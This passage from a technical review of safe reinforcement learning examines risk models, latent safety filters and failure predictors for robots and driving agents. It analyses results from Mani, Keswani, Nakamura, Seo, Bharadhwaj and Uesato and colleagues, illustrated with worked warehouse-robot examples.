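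Mani and colleagues used Island Navigation to show why an agent might need the extra input. In this small grid world, an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water, which brings a penalty and ends the run. They made four versions of the island and picked one at random for each run, so that the agent could not memorise a route. Some agents also received the distance to the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical moves.

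Agents with this information learned to expect low reward next to the water and high reward three squares away. They explored much of the island and found the best route. Agents without it learned to expect low reward everywhere, and stepped back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the run ended at 100 steps. The researchers attribute this to primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience. An agent penalized heavily at the start may stop exploring before it learns which places are safe. In a separate test with a simulated hand and a very strict cost limit, the agent learned not to move.

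In this example, the researchers supplied the exact distance to the water by hand. That distance is the smallest number of moves in which any agent could fail, whatever its policy. A steps-to-cost model instead learns from the number of moves a particular agent made before it failed. An agent that often walks along the shore without falling in will therefore produce "safe" labels for squares right beside the water. The example shows that agents benefit from good safety information, but not that a model trained on their own runs can supply it.

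### Results when everything starts from scratch

In each of the main experiments, the risk model and the policy both began untrained and learned together on one of four tasks. One task was turning a pen with a simulated hand without dropping it, and another was driving through traffic. The other two came from Safety Gym. In PointGoal1, a simple robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas. In PointButton1, it must press the correct button while avoiding the wrong buttons, hazardous areas and moving obstacles.

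Mani and colleagues added their model to four existing safe-learning algorithms. One was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the size of each policy update and is designed to keep the expected cost below a set threshold.

| Task | Performance, CPO alone | Performance, with the model | Failures or cost in training, CPO alone | Failures or cost in training, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
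| Pen | Return of 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 drops | 4,797 |
| Driving | 8.8% success | 47% | Total cost of 2,715 | 1,997 |
| PointGoal1 | Return of 6.25 | 11.63 | 1.61 per 100 steps | 1.49 |
| PointButton1 | Return of 0.91 | 2.21 | 1.64 per 100 steps | 1.53 |

Average performance and safety both improved in all 16 combinations of algorithm and task. The gains in performance were often large, but the gains in safety varied. On PointGoal1, the return rose by 86% but the cost rate fell by only 7%, a drop about as large as the reported spread in CPO's results across five training runs. A second table in the paper gives the cost reduction as 19.67%, which matches the reduction if only the cost above 1.0 per 100 steps is counted. That threshold would equal the task's limit of 10 per run if a run lasts 1,000 steps.

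The model helped more when the robot used a colour camera instead of distance sensors. In that setting, adding the model raised CPO's return on PointGoal1 from 2.54 to 8.13. This result is consistent with the model helping mainly by extracting information about danger that the policy would otherwise have to extract.

### Does experience from older policies help?

These results show that the extra input is useful, but they don't show that the model needs data from many policies. The most direct evidence on that point is a comparison of three kinds of safety input, all added to CPO:

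- A single number, the expected risk of failure under the current policy.
- A steps-to-cost distribution learned only from the current policy's runs.
- A steps-to-cost distribution learned from the runs of past policies too.

The single number brought no improvement. Mani and colleagues say this is because CPO already has a critic that estimates future cost. The distribution from current runs helped, and the one that also used past runs helped most.

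They suggest two reasons for the last result. Past policies visited more of the environment, so the model learned about more states. The model's output also changed less from one policy update to the next, which made the policy's inputs more stable. Only the first reason concerns coverage, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The broader model may also have trained on more records. To isolate the effect of breadth, an experimenter could give both models the same number of records and update them equally slowly. The comparison also measured how well the agent performed on the task it was learning, not how accurately the model predicted outcomes in states the current policy rarely visits.

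### Whole history, recent history or current runs

Mani and colleagues train the model on the agent's recent runs, using a fixed-size buffer that discards the oldest runs when it is full, although their main text describes the model as learning from the agent's "entire experience". They explain in an appendix that this is a compromise. Collecting enough runs from the current policy to cover the environment would be slow and dangerous, while a model trained on the whole history would eventually describe policies quite unlike the present one.

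Srinivasan and colleagues made a similar compromise in 2020, keeping a small buffer of recent runs to limit their critic's pessimism. They probably had a stronger reason to discard old data, because a pessimistic critic directly causes a filter to block more actions.

An example shows why the best choice can lie in between. Suppose the warehouse robot has had four successive policies, under which it fell from a certain spot on the ramp 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the time. The engineers want to estimate the latest policy's rate, 5%. An estimate from that policy's runs alone is right on average, but noisy if there are few runs. Adding the previous policy's runs doubles the data and moves the expected estimate to 7.5%. Using the runs from all four policies moves it to 18.75%. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of each estimate in percentage points.

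| Visits to the spot by each policy | Latest policy only | Latest two policies | All four policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 13.9 |

With ten visits per policy, including the previous policy's runs gives a slightly better estimate. With 100, the latest policy's own runs are enough. Using the full history does badly in both cases, and more data hardly helps, because nearly all of the error comes from the old policies' higher failure rates. But if the latest policy never visits the spot, its runs provide no estimate there, and the older runs are the only evidence. Such states are the main reason to train on many versions of the agent.

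The published evidence is consistent with this picture but doesn't confirm it. Fresh runs worked better in Srinivasan and colleagues' quadruped test, while Mani and colleagues found that recent history worked better than current runs alone. Neither experiment compared all three options, and the first used the risk model as a filter while the second used it as an input. The right amount of history probably also depends on how quickly the policy changes, since a buffer of 1,000 runs might span two similar policies or fifty very different ones.

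### From pressing buttons to reaching goals

The transfer experiment used PointButton1 as the source task and PointGoal1 as the target. In the standard version of Safety Gym, the robot has a separate set of distance readings for each kind of object. The two tasks contain different objects, so a model trained on one could not accept the other's input. Mani and colleagues merged the readings into one set that gives the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction.

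They tested the transferred model first with a new policy that started from scratch on PointGoal1, and then with a policy that also came from PointButton1. The results are learning curves, summarised here in words.

| Policy on the target | Risk model on the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Transferred and frozen | Learned faster than plain CPO and met the cost limit sooner, but ended below a model trained on the target from the start |
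| From scratch | Transferred and fine-tuned | Ended about level with a model trained on the target, and met the cost limit sooner |
| Transferred | Transferred and frozen | Learned much faster than plain CPO with a transferred policy |
| Transferred | Transferred and fine-tuned | Learned faster still, and kept to the cost limit better |

A frozen model therefore helped the agent early on but held it back later. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in where the unsafe states lie in the two tasks. Fine-tuning closed the gap but required new data from the target task, including some failures.

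The rows with a new policy give cleaner evidence of the risk model's effect. When the policy transfers too, the agent with the risk model starts with a policy that was trained alongside that model on PointButton1, where such policies earned more than twice the return of plain CPO. That better start may explain part of the agent's lead on PointGoal1.

Another test changed the cost limit from 10 per run in the source task to other values in the target. Agents that received the frozen model and its policy again learned faster than plain CPO with a transferred policy, and they stayed within the various limits. Changing the limit doesn't move the hazards, so what the model learned about them should remain useful. But a stricter limit also produces a more careful policy, which can change the actual number of steps before a failure.

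PointGoal1 was a fairly easy target for this model. Both tasks use the same robot and sensors, and both contain hazardous areas to avoid. The source task adds wrong buttons and moving obstacles, so its data probably covers most of the dangers in the target. Srinivasan and colleagues, by contrast, moved in the harder direction, from a slower run to a faster one. The PointGoal1 test also tolerates errors in the model, because a new policy can learn to correct for consistent errors in its risk input and can rely on its own sensors where the model is useless. Faster learning shows that the model's output contained useful information, but not that the predicted numbers of steps were accurate.

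The experiment also did not test how well a model trained on a single policy's runs would transfer, because every transferred model had learned from the runs of several policies. A direct test would train both kinds of model on PointButton1 with equal amounts of data, freeze them, and give each to a new policy on PointGoal1. Comparing their predictions with the outcomes there would show whether broader data made the model more accurate on the new task or only gave the policy a steadier input. The claim that varied experience helps a risk model generalise across tasks is therefore plausible but untested in this work.

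The limited buffer could even be a drawback for a policy that starts from scratch. By the end of training on the source task, the buffer holds runs from fairly experienced policies, so its labels reflect how long those policies survive. A new policy on the target task would fail sooner from the same states. The old, reckless runs that the program discarded might have matched the new policy's behavior better.

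### A second test on recorded traffic

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested the method on scenes from two datasets of recorded traffic, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and NuPlan. A simulated car drove through each scene while the other vehicles reacted to it. The car incurred a cost when it hit something or left the road. The researchers trained agents using five algorithms, with and without a steps-to-cost model, on 5,000 scenes from each dataset, and tested them on 1,000 others.

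When the training and test scenes came from the same dataset, the model raised the success rate for four of the five algorithms on Waymo but for only two on NuPlan. The exception on Waymo was CPO, whose success rate fell from 88% to 82%. CPO's success rate also fell on NuPlan, from 79% to 78%, although its cost fell on both datasets. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that CPO's cautious updates combine with the safety information to make the agent too conservative in complex traffic.

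On the original driving task, by contrast, the same addition raised CPO's success rate from 8.8% to 47%. The tasks differ in many ways, but different baselines may explain part of the contrast. Mani and colleagues had trouble getting the standard algorithms to train at all on the driving task, so there was much more room to improve.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also tested each trained agent on the other dataset without further training. Each cell in the table shows the result without the model, then with it. Success is the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination, and cost is the average per scene.

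| Algorithm | Success, NuPlan to Waymo | Cost, NuPlan to Waymo | Success, Waymo to NuPlan | Cost, Waymo to NuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 76% → 72% | 2.12 → 2.63 | 79% → 83% | 2.13 → 0.86 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 75% → 60% | 3.49 → 1.45 | 65% → 49% | 2.85 → 1.61 |
| TRPO-PID | 42% → 69% | 2.95 → 5.43 | 56% → 65% | 9.70 → 3.25 |
| OnCRPO | 90% → 71% | 7.61 → 3.81 | 75% → 77% | 2.50 → 4.56 |
| P3O | 74% → 92% | 2.22 → 2.68 | 75% → 56% | 3.23 → 1.79 |

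The researchers conclude that the model improves generalisation in several cases. It raised success in five of the ten transfers and lowered cost in six, but did both in only two. Averaged over all ten, success barely changed, from 71% without the model to 69% with it, while cost fell from 3.9 to 2.8. Some of the reduction in cost may reflect more cautious driving. In both transfers with PPO-Lagrangian, for example, cost fell by more than 40%, but the car also covered less distance or reached fewer destinations. The significance tests compare results across scenes, so they don't measure how much retraining the agents would change the figures.

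The model helped most clearly when the researchers added random noise to the car's distance sensors. Plain CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even with fairly little noise, while the cost of CPO with the model stayed below 3 at every noise level tested. The model received the same noisy readings, but the policy that used it chose more consistent actions.

The study doesn't establish how much history to keep. Keswani and Bhattacharyya say their buffer draws on the entire history of safety-relevant experience, and their published algorithm has no step that discards old runs. If the code works the same way, they tested a broader mixture of policies than the original experiments did but did not compare the full history with a shorter one.

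A different kind of breadth, more varied training scenes, seems to have helped the agents transfer between datasets. Waymo scenes are more varied than NuPlan scenes, with an average of 85 vehicles each instead of 52, longer routes and more intersections. Without the steps-to-cost model, agents trained on NuPlan had an average success rate on Waymo 10 percentage points below that of agents trained on Waymo. Agents trained on Waymo were only 5 points behind on NuPlan. With the model, the gaps were 15 and 9 points, so the model did not reduce the loss of success from changing datasets.

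## A safety filter trained on cautious behaviour and applied to another policy

The risk models in the last two sections predict what will happen under a particular policy or mixture of policies, so their correct answers change when the policy does. A filter can avoid this by scoring each situation on how well the best possible policy for avoiding failure could do from there. That score is the same whichever policy performs the task, so in principle engineers could train the filter once and attach it to any policy. But the filter has to learn the score from data generated by some policy. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study the resulting problem on a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets, and propose a remedy.

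### From camera images to a changed action

The arm's task policy learned from 215 human demonstrations and works directly from camera images. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately gripped the closed end of the bag, so that the sweets fell out when the arm lifted it. Nobody has good equations for how a soft bag of sweets moves, so Nakamura and colleagues build their filter from learned parts.

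A world model is a network that predicts how a situation will change if the robot takes a given action. It compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Most of the filter's training can then happen in runs simulated by the world model, without spilling real sweets.

A failure classifier detects spills. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and the classifier learns to give each latent state a number, called the margin, that is positive for safe states and negative for failed ones.

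The reachability value uses the margin to look ahead:

V(s) = the smaller of margin(s) and the highest V(s′) that any action can reach.

The value is the smallest margin the robot will have if it does everything it can to avoid failure. Suppose the margin is the warehouse robot's distance from the edge of the dock, and the robot is two metres away and rolling towards it. If the hardest possible braking would stop it half a metre from the edge, the value is 0.5. If nothing can stop it in time, the value is negative, even though the robot is still on the dock. This is close to the lowest achievable risk from the first section, but it measures distance from failure instead of the probability of failure, so higher values are safer.

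Two networks learn this value together inside the world model. A safety policy is trained to stay as far from failure as possible, and a critic estimates the value of taking a given action and then avoiding failure as well as possible.

Earlier filters of this kind follow the task policy until its action scores too low, then hand control to the safety policy. Nakamura and colleagues' filter, LatentCBF, makes the smallest change it can. It picks the action closest to the task policy's choice that satisfies

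Q(s, a) ≥ α · Q(s, safest action),

apart from a small allowance for learning errors. With α = 0.85, the robot can give up at most 15% of its best available margin in one step. On the real arm, the program scores 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds, and the safety policy takes over if none of them qualifies.

### Whose actions fill the buffer

The definition of the reachability value doesn't depend on the task policy, but in the usual training method the critic's replay buffer holds only imagined runs of the safety policy. An easy way to avoid spilling an open bag is to leave it alone, so those runs may never include a grasp. The critic then has little or no data on dragging or lifting the bag, which are the actions it must score when the task policy is running. The coverage bound doesn't help here, just as it didn't for route Z in the warehouse. The problem matters more for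 LatentCBF than for a switching filter because LatentCBF compares the scores of many actions close to the one the task policy chooses.

Nakamura and colleagues fill half of the buffer with the task policy's behaviour. Each imagined run starts from a recorded observation. Half the time, the task policy plans 16 actions from that observation and the world model simulates the first eight. Otherwise, the safety policy acts for eight steps. The runs are short because the world model's predictions get worse over longer ones. The task policy stays fixed.

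The scores also depend on the task policy because the program trains the critic on the recorded next action. This can cause the bias that Srinivasan and colleagues tried to limit in their critic. If the task policy drags the bag along the table and then lifts it by the closed end, the critic will rate the drag as dangerous, even though the arm could still have stopped before lifting. The bias can only lower the scores, so it makes the filter more cautious, which might lead to unnecessary interventions on a more careful task policy. The bias may have done little harm here, since every filter let the task policy succeed in all 20 trials from the one starting position where it reliably gripped the bag safely.

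### Separating the mixed data from the smoother classifier

LatentCBF made interventions 45% smaller in simulation and raised the share of safe lifts on the real arm from 38% to 80%. But Nakamura and colleagues also introduced a smoother failure classifier, and their comparisons show that both of these main results depend on it.

An ordinary classifier's output jumps at the boundary between safe and failed states. Until the robot is almost at that boundary, most actions get similarly high scores, so the filter can't distinguish the slightly safer ones. The smoother version adds a gradient penalty, which discourages steep changes in the output between safe and failed examples. In a simulation of a car steering around two obstacles, the penalty cut the largest one-step change in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17 without reducing accuracy.

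Nakamura and colleagues also prove that the value is at most c times as steep as the margin, where c is the larger of 1 and (1 − γ)/(1 − γL). Here γ is the discount factor used in training, and L bounds the factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states when the robot takes the same action in both. The proof requires γL to be below 1. With their published discount factor of 0.995, L must be below about 1.005, so one step can increase that distance by less than about 0.5%. They acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in a latent space. The bound shows that a smooth classifier is sufficient for a smooth value, but how much it helps has to be measured in the experiments.

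In the car simulation, when both filters used the smoother classifier, the average change to the steering command was 2.0 with a switching filter and 1.1 with LatentCBF, which is the headline 45% reduction. With the ordinary classifier, the figures were 1.5 and 1.3, a 13% reduction. The headline figure is inflated because the smoother classifier made the switching filter's interventions larger. LatentCBF with the smoother classifier made interventions about 27% smaller than those of a switching filter with the ordinary classifier. The simulation did not compare critics trained with and without the task policy's data.

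The table gives the results for the real arm, averaged over 20 trials from each of three starting positions. In a stalled trial, the arm neither spilled the sweets nor lifted the bag.

| Filter | Classifier | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | Smoother | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smallest change | Ordinary | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smallest change | Smoother | 0% | 20% | 80% |

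The switching filter turned every spill into a stall, and so did the smallest-change filter with the ordinary classifier. Only the smallest-change filter with the smoother classifier increased the number of successful lifts. All three filters appear to have been trained on mixed data, so this comparison doesn't show what effect the mixing had.

The evidence for mixing comes from a smaller test. The arm began with the closed end of the bag in its grip and performed a fixed diagonal lift, which always spilled the sweets without a filter. Nakamura and colleagues compared two critics that both used the smoother classifier, only one of which had trained on the task policy's runs. With the critic that had not trained on those runs, the arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials. With the critic that had, the arm spilled sweets less often and slid the bag along the table instead of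 lifting it. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the paper plots only ten paths per filter, so the 20% may represent just two spills. The test also began after the arm had gripped the bag, so it did not check the critic's scores for grasping.

Nakamura and colleagues did not test the filter on a second learned task policy. Their closest test was the fixed lift, in which the arm followed a script instead of the task policy. But the demonstrations used to train the task policy included similar lifts, so the mixed buffer probably covered them. A new policy that gripped the bag differently could again expose the critic to situations outside its training data. The world model might fail too, because its 735 training runs included the original task policy's behaviour. Engineers could add the new policy's runs and retrain, but they would then be fitting the filter to each policy instead of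 transferring it. Runs from many past policies, like those Mani and colleagues used, might provide broader coverage, but Nakamura and colleagues used only one task policy.

### Overestimating the risk of unfamiliar actions

If engineers don't know which policy will come next, they can't collect its data in advance. They can instead make the filter treat unfamiliar actions as dangerous, which is a form of the pessimism described in the first section. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, applied this idea to a critic that predicts the probability of failure. During training, they add a term to the critic's loss:

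α × (average risk score of recorded actions − average risk score of the current policy's actions).

Here α sets how strong the caution is. Minimising this term raises the scores of actions that the current policy chooses more often than they appear in the recorded data. If the policy chooses each action as often as it appears in the data, the two averages cancel and the term does not inflate the scores. Both averages use states from the replay buffer, so the term directly raises scores for unfamiliar actions in familiar states, but not for actions in unfamiliar states.

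Like SQRL's filter, theirs looks for an action that scores below a threshold and takes the lowest-scoring one if it finds none, here after 100 draws. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the permitted failure rate minus the recent one. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a permitted rate of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, it is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If the recent rate exceeds the permitted rate, the threshold is negative and the filter rejects even an action with a score of zero.

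In five simulated environments, including mazes with traps and a walking quadruped, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Robots with stricter limits failed less often but learned more slowly. Even with a permitted failure rate of zero, robots failed early in training because the critic had not yet learned enough to be reliable. Bharadhwaj and colleagues did not count the harmless actions the filter rejected, and they kept each robot on the same task.

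*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* instead combines several critics and gives weight to the most pessimistic ones. This method can also become too cautious when conditions change, especially if it predicts failures over a long horizon.

### Treating disagreement as failure

The world model can also be wrong about unfamiliar actions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data never shows a simulated car entering one of two hazards. When the world model predicts what happens as the car drives into that hazard, the predicted car suddenly jumps to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the hazard is harmless.

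The method, UNISafe, estimates when the world model's predictions are unreliable. It uses several small networks, five in the robot tasks, trained on the same data to predict the next latent state. Their predictions tend to differ more for unfamiliar actions than for familiar ones. If the difference exceeds a threshold, UNISafe counts the result as a failure, as it would a toppled block. The reachability value accounts for these failures, so the filter also avoids situations that would lead to unfamiliar ones later.

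To set the threshold for a simulated task with blocks, Seo and colleagues set aside 100 recorded runs. For each run, they found the level of disagreement that only 5% of its steps exceeded. They used the 96th smallest of these 100 levels as the threshold. This guarantees that, with at least 95% probability, the filter will flag no more than 5% of the steps in a new run from the same source as unfamiliar. The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar behaviour, but not the number of dangerous actions that the filter misses. It also doesn't apply when a different policy produces the runs.

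In the block task, an arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The world model and filters were trained on 3,000 runs of one task policy. Seo and colleagues then tested the filters on that policy and on a second policy trained to imitate 200 safe runs.

| Task policy | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
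| Original | None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original | Ordinary | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Original | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Second | None | 52% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Second | Ordinary | 42% | 51% | 7% | 9% |
| Second | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% | 38% |

The ordinary filter reduced failures for the original policy but increased them for the second. This is direct evidence that a filter can stop working when the task policy changes, even though the value it is trained to estimate does not depend on that policy. UNISafe reduced failures for both policies. When the blocks varied in size, weight and friction, UNISafe lowered the second policy's failure rate from 58% to 31%, while the ordinary filter raised it to 62%.

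### The cost in harmless actions

UNISafe's caution led to a larger increase in unfinished runs for the second policy than for the original one. Compared with no filter, the original policy's failures fell by 21 percentage points, while its successes rose by 14 points and its unfinished runs by 7. The second policy's failures fell by 29 points, but its successes rose by only 5 and its unfinished runs by 24. Most of the second policy's reduction in failures was therefore matched by an increase in unfinished runs. UNISafe overrode the same share of actions for both policies, so that share doesn't reflect the difference between them, or how many of the overridden actions were harmless.

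The simulated car gives a more direct measure because Seo and colleagues could calculate which states were truly safe. The training data for this test contained no failures. The researchers raised and lowered the disagreement threshold from its calibrated value.

| Disagreement threshold | Safe states classed as dangerous | Dangerous states classed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter by 0.3 | 15% | 3% |
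| Calibrated | 7% | 5% |
| Looser by 0.3 | 1% | 56% |

Tightening the threshold doubled the number of false alarms and caught only a few more dangerous states. Loosening it made the filter almost useless. The calibrated value worked well here, but a new policy could change how often the networks disagree in safe states, and engineers would then need new runs to recalibrate the threshold.

How the program measures unfamiliarity matters too. One alternative measure checked only whether the imagined latent state resembled the training data. It classed 44% of the car's dangerous states as safe, because the world model tends to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking predictions. Another, tested in the block task, did not separate the networks' disagreement from ordinary randomness. It overrode 51% of the original policy's actions and left 28% of runs unfinished, so the arm succeeded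 less often than without a filter.

Seo and colleagues also tried replacing the disagreement measure with a conservative loss like that of Bharadhwaj and colleagues. When they applied it to imagined runs, the filter overrode 55% of actions and the arm still failed 41% of the time, the same rate as with no filter. They argue that inflating the scores distorts the boundary between safe and unsafe states, which a filter needs to locate accurately. The result suggests that inflated scores are a poor basis for a filter trained once on fixed data. It is consistent with the earlier success of conservative critics, which kept learning from new experience.

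In a Jenga experiment with a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of trials with the ordinary filter and 8% with UNISafe. Every sequence was dangerous, so the experiment could not measure how much the filters interfere with harmless behaviour.

Disagreement can miss errors because the networks all learn from the same data and may agree on a wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be inaccurate even in familiar situations. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) adds that filters can be unreliable when an action might have several outcomes but they consider only the world model's standard prediction. The encoder can also cause unnecessary blocking. If it gives a safe state and an unsafe state the same latent representation, the filter has to treat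 them alike, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains.

Broader data reduces the need for this caution. In another version of the car task, Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 careful runs that avoided all danger and added varying numbers of random ones. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a filter's accuracy on safe and on dangerous states. With no random runs, the ordinary filter scored 0.50, no better than guessing, while UNISafe scored 0.84. With 50 random runs, the ordinary filter scored 0.84 and UNISafe 0.93, and with 500 both reached 0.97. Failures made up almost 7% of the training data with 500 random runs, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be expensive on a real robot.

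## A failure predictor trained on weaker agents and used to test a stronger one

Engineers can also use a risk model to choose tests for an agent before they deploy it. A wrong score then mostly wastes tests instead of causing an accident. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method of this kind from DeepMind. The method trains a failure predictor on weaker versions of an agent to predict where the strong version is likely to fail.

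### Too few failures to learn from

In one task, an agent controlled a simulated humanoid body and had to stay standing. After nearly 300,000 training runs, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. An engineer who tests such an agent from random starting poses has a 37% chance of seeing no falls in 110,000 runs, and could easily conclude that it never falls. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, the engineer would need about 330,000 runs, more than the agent needed for training.

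The agent's own test runs can't provide enough training data for a predictor either, because collecting even 100 falls would take about 11 million runs. Failure examples become rarer as a policy improves, and this is an extreme case.

The failure predictor f(x) estimates the probability that a run from starting condition x will fail. For the humanoid, x is the starting pose. In the second test domain, where an agent drives a simulated racing car and fails if it hits a wall, x is the shape of the track. The tester can choose x but not the random events during the run, so the same start can lead to failure in one run and success in another. Unlike a safety critic, the predictor gives one score per run, before the run begins.

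### Learning from the agent's own past

Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on runs from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. These runs had already been recorded during the agent's training, so the predictor needed no new ones. The researchers left out the start of training, when the agent failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 runs for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

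The predictor also receives a number for how far training had progressed at the time of each run and, for the humanoid, the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions. With inputs like these, a predictor can give different answers for a clumsy early version of the agent and a skilled late one, instead of averaging their failure rates. Mani and colleagues' steps-to-cost model also learned from past policies, but it had no input to identify them.

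A simple case shows why failures from weaker versions of an agent might help. Suppose the true failure probability is g(x) · h(θ), where g depends only on the starting condition x and h only on the version of the agent, θ. If a weak version fails 100 times as often as the strong one, it provides 100 times as many failures for learning g from the same number of runs. The predictor may get h badly wrong for the strong version, which has so few failures. However, this error multiplies all of that version's scores by the same number, so it doesn't affect the ranking of starting conditions or the sampling method described below.

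### Searching for one failure

To find a failure, the program draws 1,000 random starting conditions for driving, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and runs the agent only from the one with the highest score. It repeats this until a run fails. The table gives the expected number of runs before the first failure, as the median over five agents.

| Domain | Random testing | Replaying starts that failed in training | Failure predictor |
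|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | No better than random testing | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

Even including the time to train the predictor, the typical search took 76 minutes instead of 77 hours for the humanoid and about 6 minutes instead of 2.7 hours for driving.

Replaying an agent's old failures is simpler than using a failure predictor, but less reliable. One humanoid agent could handle every starting condition that had made it fall in training, though it still fell from others. The driving agent had trained on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, so hardly any of the old tracks could appear in the test. The driving predictor therefore had to transfer to easier tracks as well as to a stronger agent.

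Drawing ten times as many candidates reduced the search to 3 runs for driving and 11 for the humanoid. This suggests the highest scores were fairly trustworthy. If they had come mainly from errors, choosing more extreme scores would probably have slowed the search.

### Estimating the failure rate

Failures found this way show that the agent can fail but not how often it will, because the search deliberately picks difficult starts. Importance sampling corrects for that choice. Let p(x) be the probability of starting condition x in normal use, and let q(x) be the probability that the tester chooses it. After n runs, the estimate is

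estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ [p(xₜ) / q(xₜ)] · cₜ,

where cₜ is 1 if run t failed and 0 otherwise. A start that the tester chooses ten times as often as it occurs in normal use counts for a tenth as much. The coverage bound in the first section uses a similar ratio to limit an unknown error. Here the tester sets q, so the program can calculate the ratio and correct for it.

The choice of q, called the proposal distribution, determines how much the estimate varies from one set of tests to the next. Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is lowest when

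q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √f*(x),

where f* is the true failure probability. The proof works by minimising the sum of p(x)² · f*(x) / q(x), the only part of the variance that depends on q. The square root appears because the outcome of a run is partly random. If every start either always failed or never did, f* would be 1 or 0, and the rule would be to test only the failing starts.

Since f* is unknown, the program uses the learned f in its place. It draws a start from p, keeps it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draws another. Rejecting a start takes almost no compute because the program doesn't run the agent from it.

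Suppose 1% of the warehouse robot's runs start on the ramp with a tall load, where it fails 4% of the time. The other 99% have ordinary starts and fail once in a million runs. The true failure rate is then 0.000401, or about 1 in 2,500. With an exact predictor, the rule gives these figures:

| Start | Share of normal use | Share of tests | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 33% | 2.99 |
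| Ramp | 1% | 67% | 0.015 |

In 1,000 tests, about 669 start on the ramp and 27 of those fail. Multiplying 27 by the weight of 0.015 and dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.0004, which matches the true failure rate. In 1,000 random tests, the engineer would expect 0.4 failures. Random testing would need about 46 times as many runs to match the accuracy of the weighted estimate.

Uesato and colleagues counted how many runs an estimate needed to fall within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. They had measured the true rates separately, with 5 million random runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

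| Domain | Random testing | Weighted estimate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The savings are much smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding one failure, because an accurate estimate requires runs from all the places where the agent fails.

The estimates also helped in choosing among 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor failed less than a third as often as the one random testing would select. The failure rate rose and fell over training, so the last version was not necessarily the safest.

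### What a bad predictor costs

The weights correct for whatever q the tester uses. A bad predictor therefore does not bias the estimate as long as every start from which the agent can fail has some chance of being selected, but an unbiased estimate can still be almost useless.

Suppose the warehouse predictor transfers so badly that it swaps the two scores, giving ordinary starts 4% and the ramp one in a million. The program now tests the ramp about once in 20,000 runs, and a failure there has a weight of 198. In 1,000 tests, there is a 99.7% chance of seeing no failures and estimating the rate as zero. If the robot does fail on the ramp, the estimate jumps to about 20%, roughly 500 times too high. Over many repetitions these estimates average out to the correct rate, but an engineer who runs the 1,000 tests only once will almost certainly conclude that the robot is safe.

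If the predictor gives the ramp a score of exactly zero, the program never tests it. The estimate then settles at about one in a million, 400 times too low, and more tests won't correct it.

The 2018 design has some protection against this. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the risk, which leads to extra tests but not missed failures. The humanoid predictor compares each start with the 32 most similar ones in its records, and its score moves towards 50% if none of them is close. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running random tests alongside the weighted ones and using the random estimate if it includes several failures. In the worst case, this doubles the number of runs.

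The tester can also reserve a fixed share of the tests for random starts. If that share is 10%, every start has at least a tenth of its normal chance of selection, so no failure can have a weight above 10. Even with the swapped scores, the tester would then need at most about ten times as many runs as with purely random testing.

### Do strong and weak agents fail in the same places?

The method saves tests only if the strong agent's failures resemble those of its weaker versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient if the failures are completely different. For example, the final warehouse robot might drive faster than the early version and skid on a wet aisle where the early version never had trouble. The predictor would probably give that aisle a low score. A search for failures would then keep finding falls from the ramp, and an estimate of the failure rate would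 usually be too low.

Their evidence for the assumption is indirect but fairly good. The predictor found failures quickly for all ten agents, and the estimated rates agreed with the results of millions of random runs. They argue that the large weights would have made the estimates erratic if the program had tested some kinds of failure far too rarely. But an estimate that missed half of all failures would still be within a factor of three of the truth, so this test could overlook a less common kind of failure.

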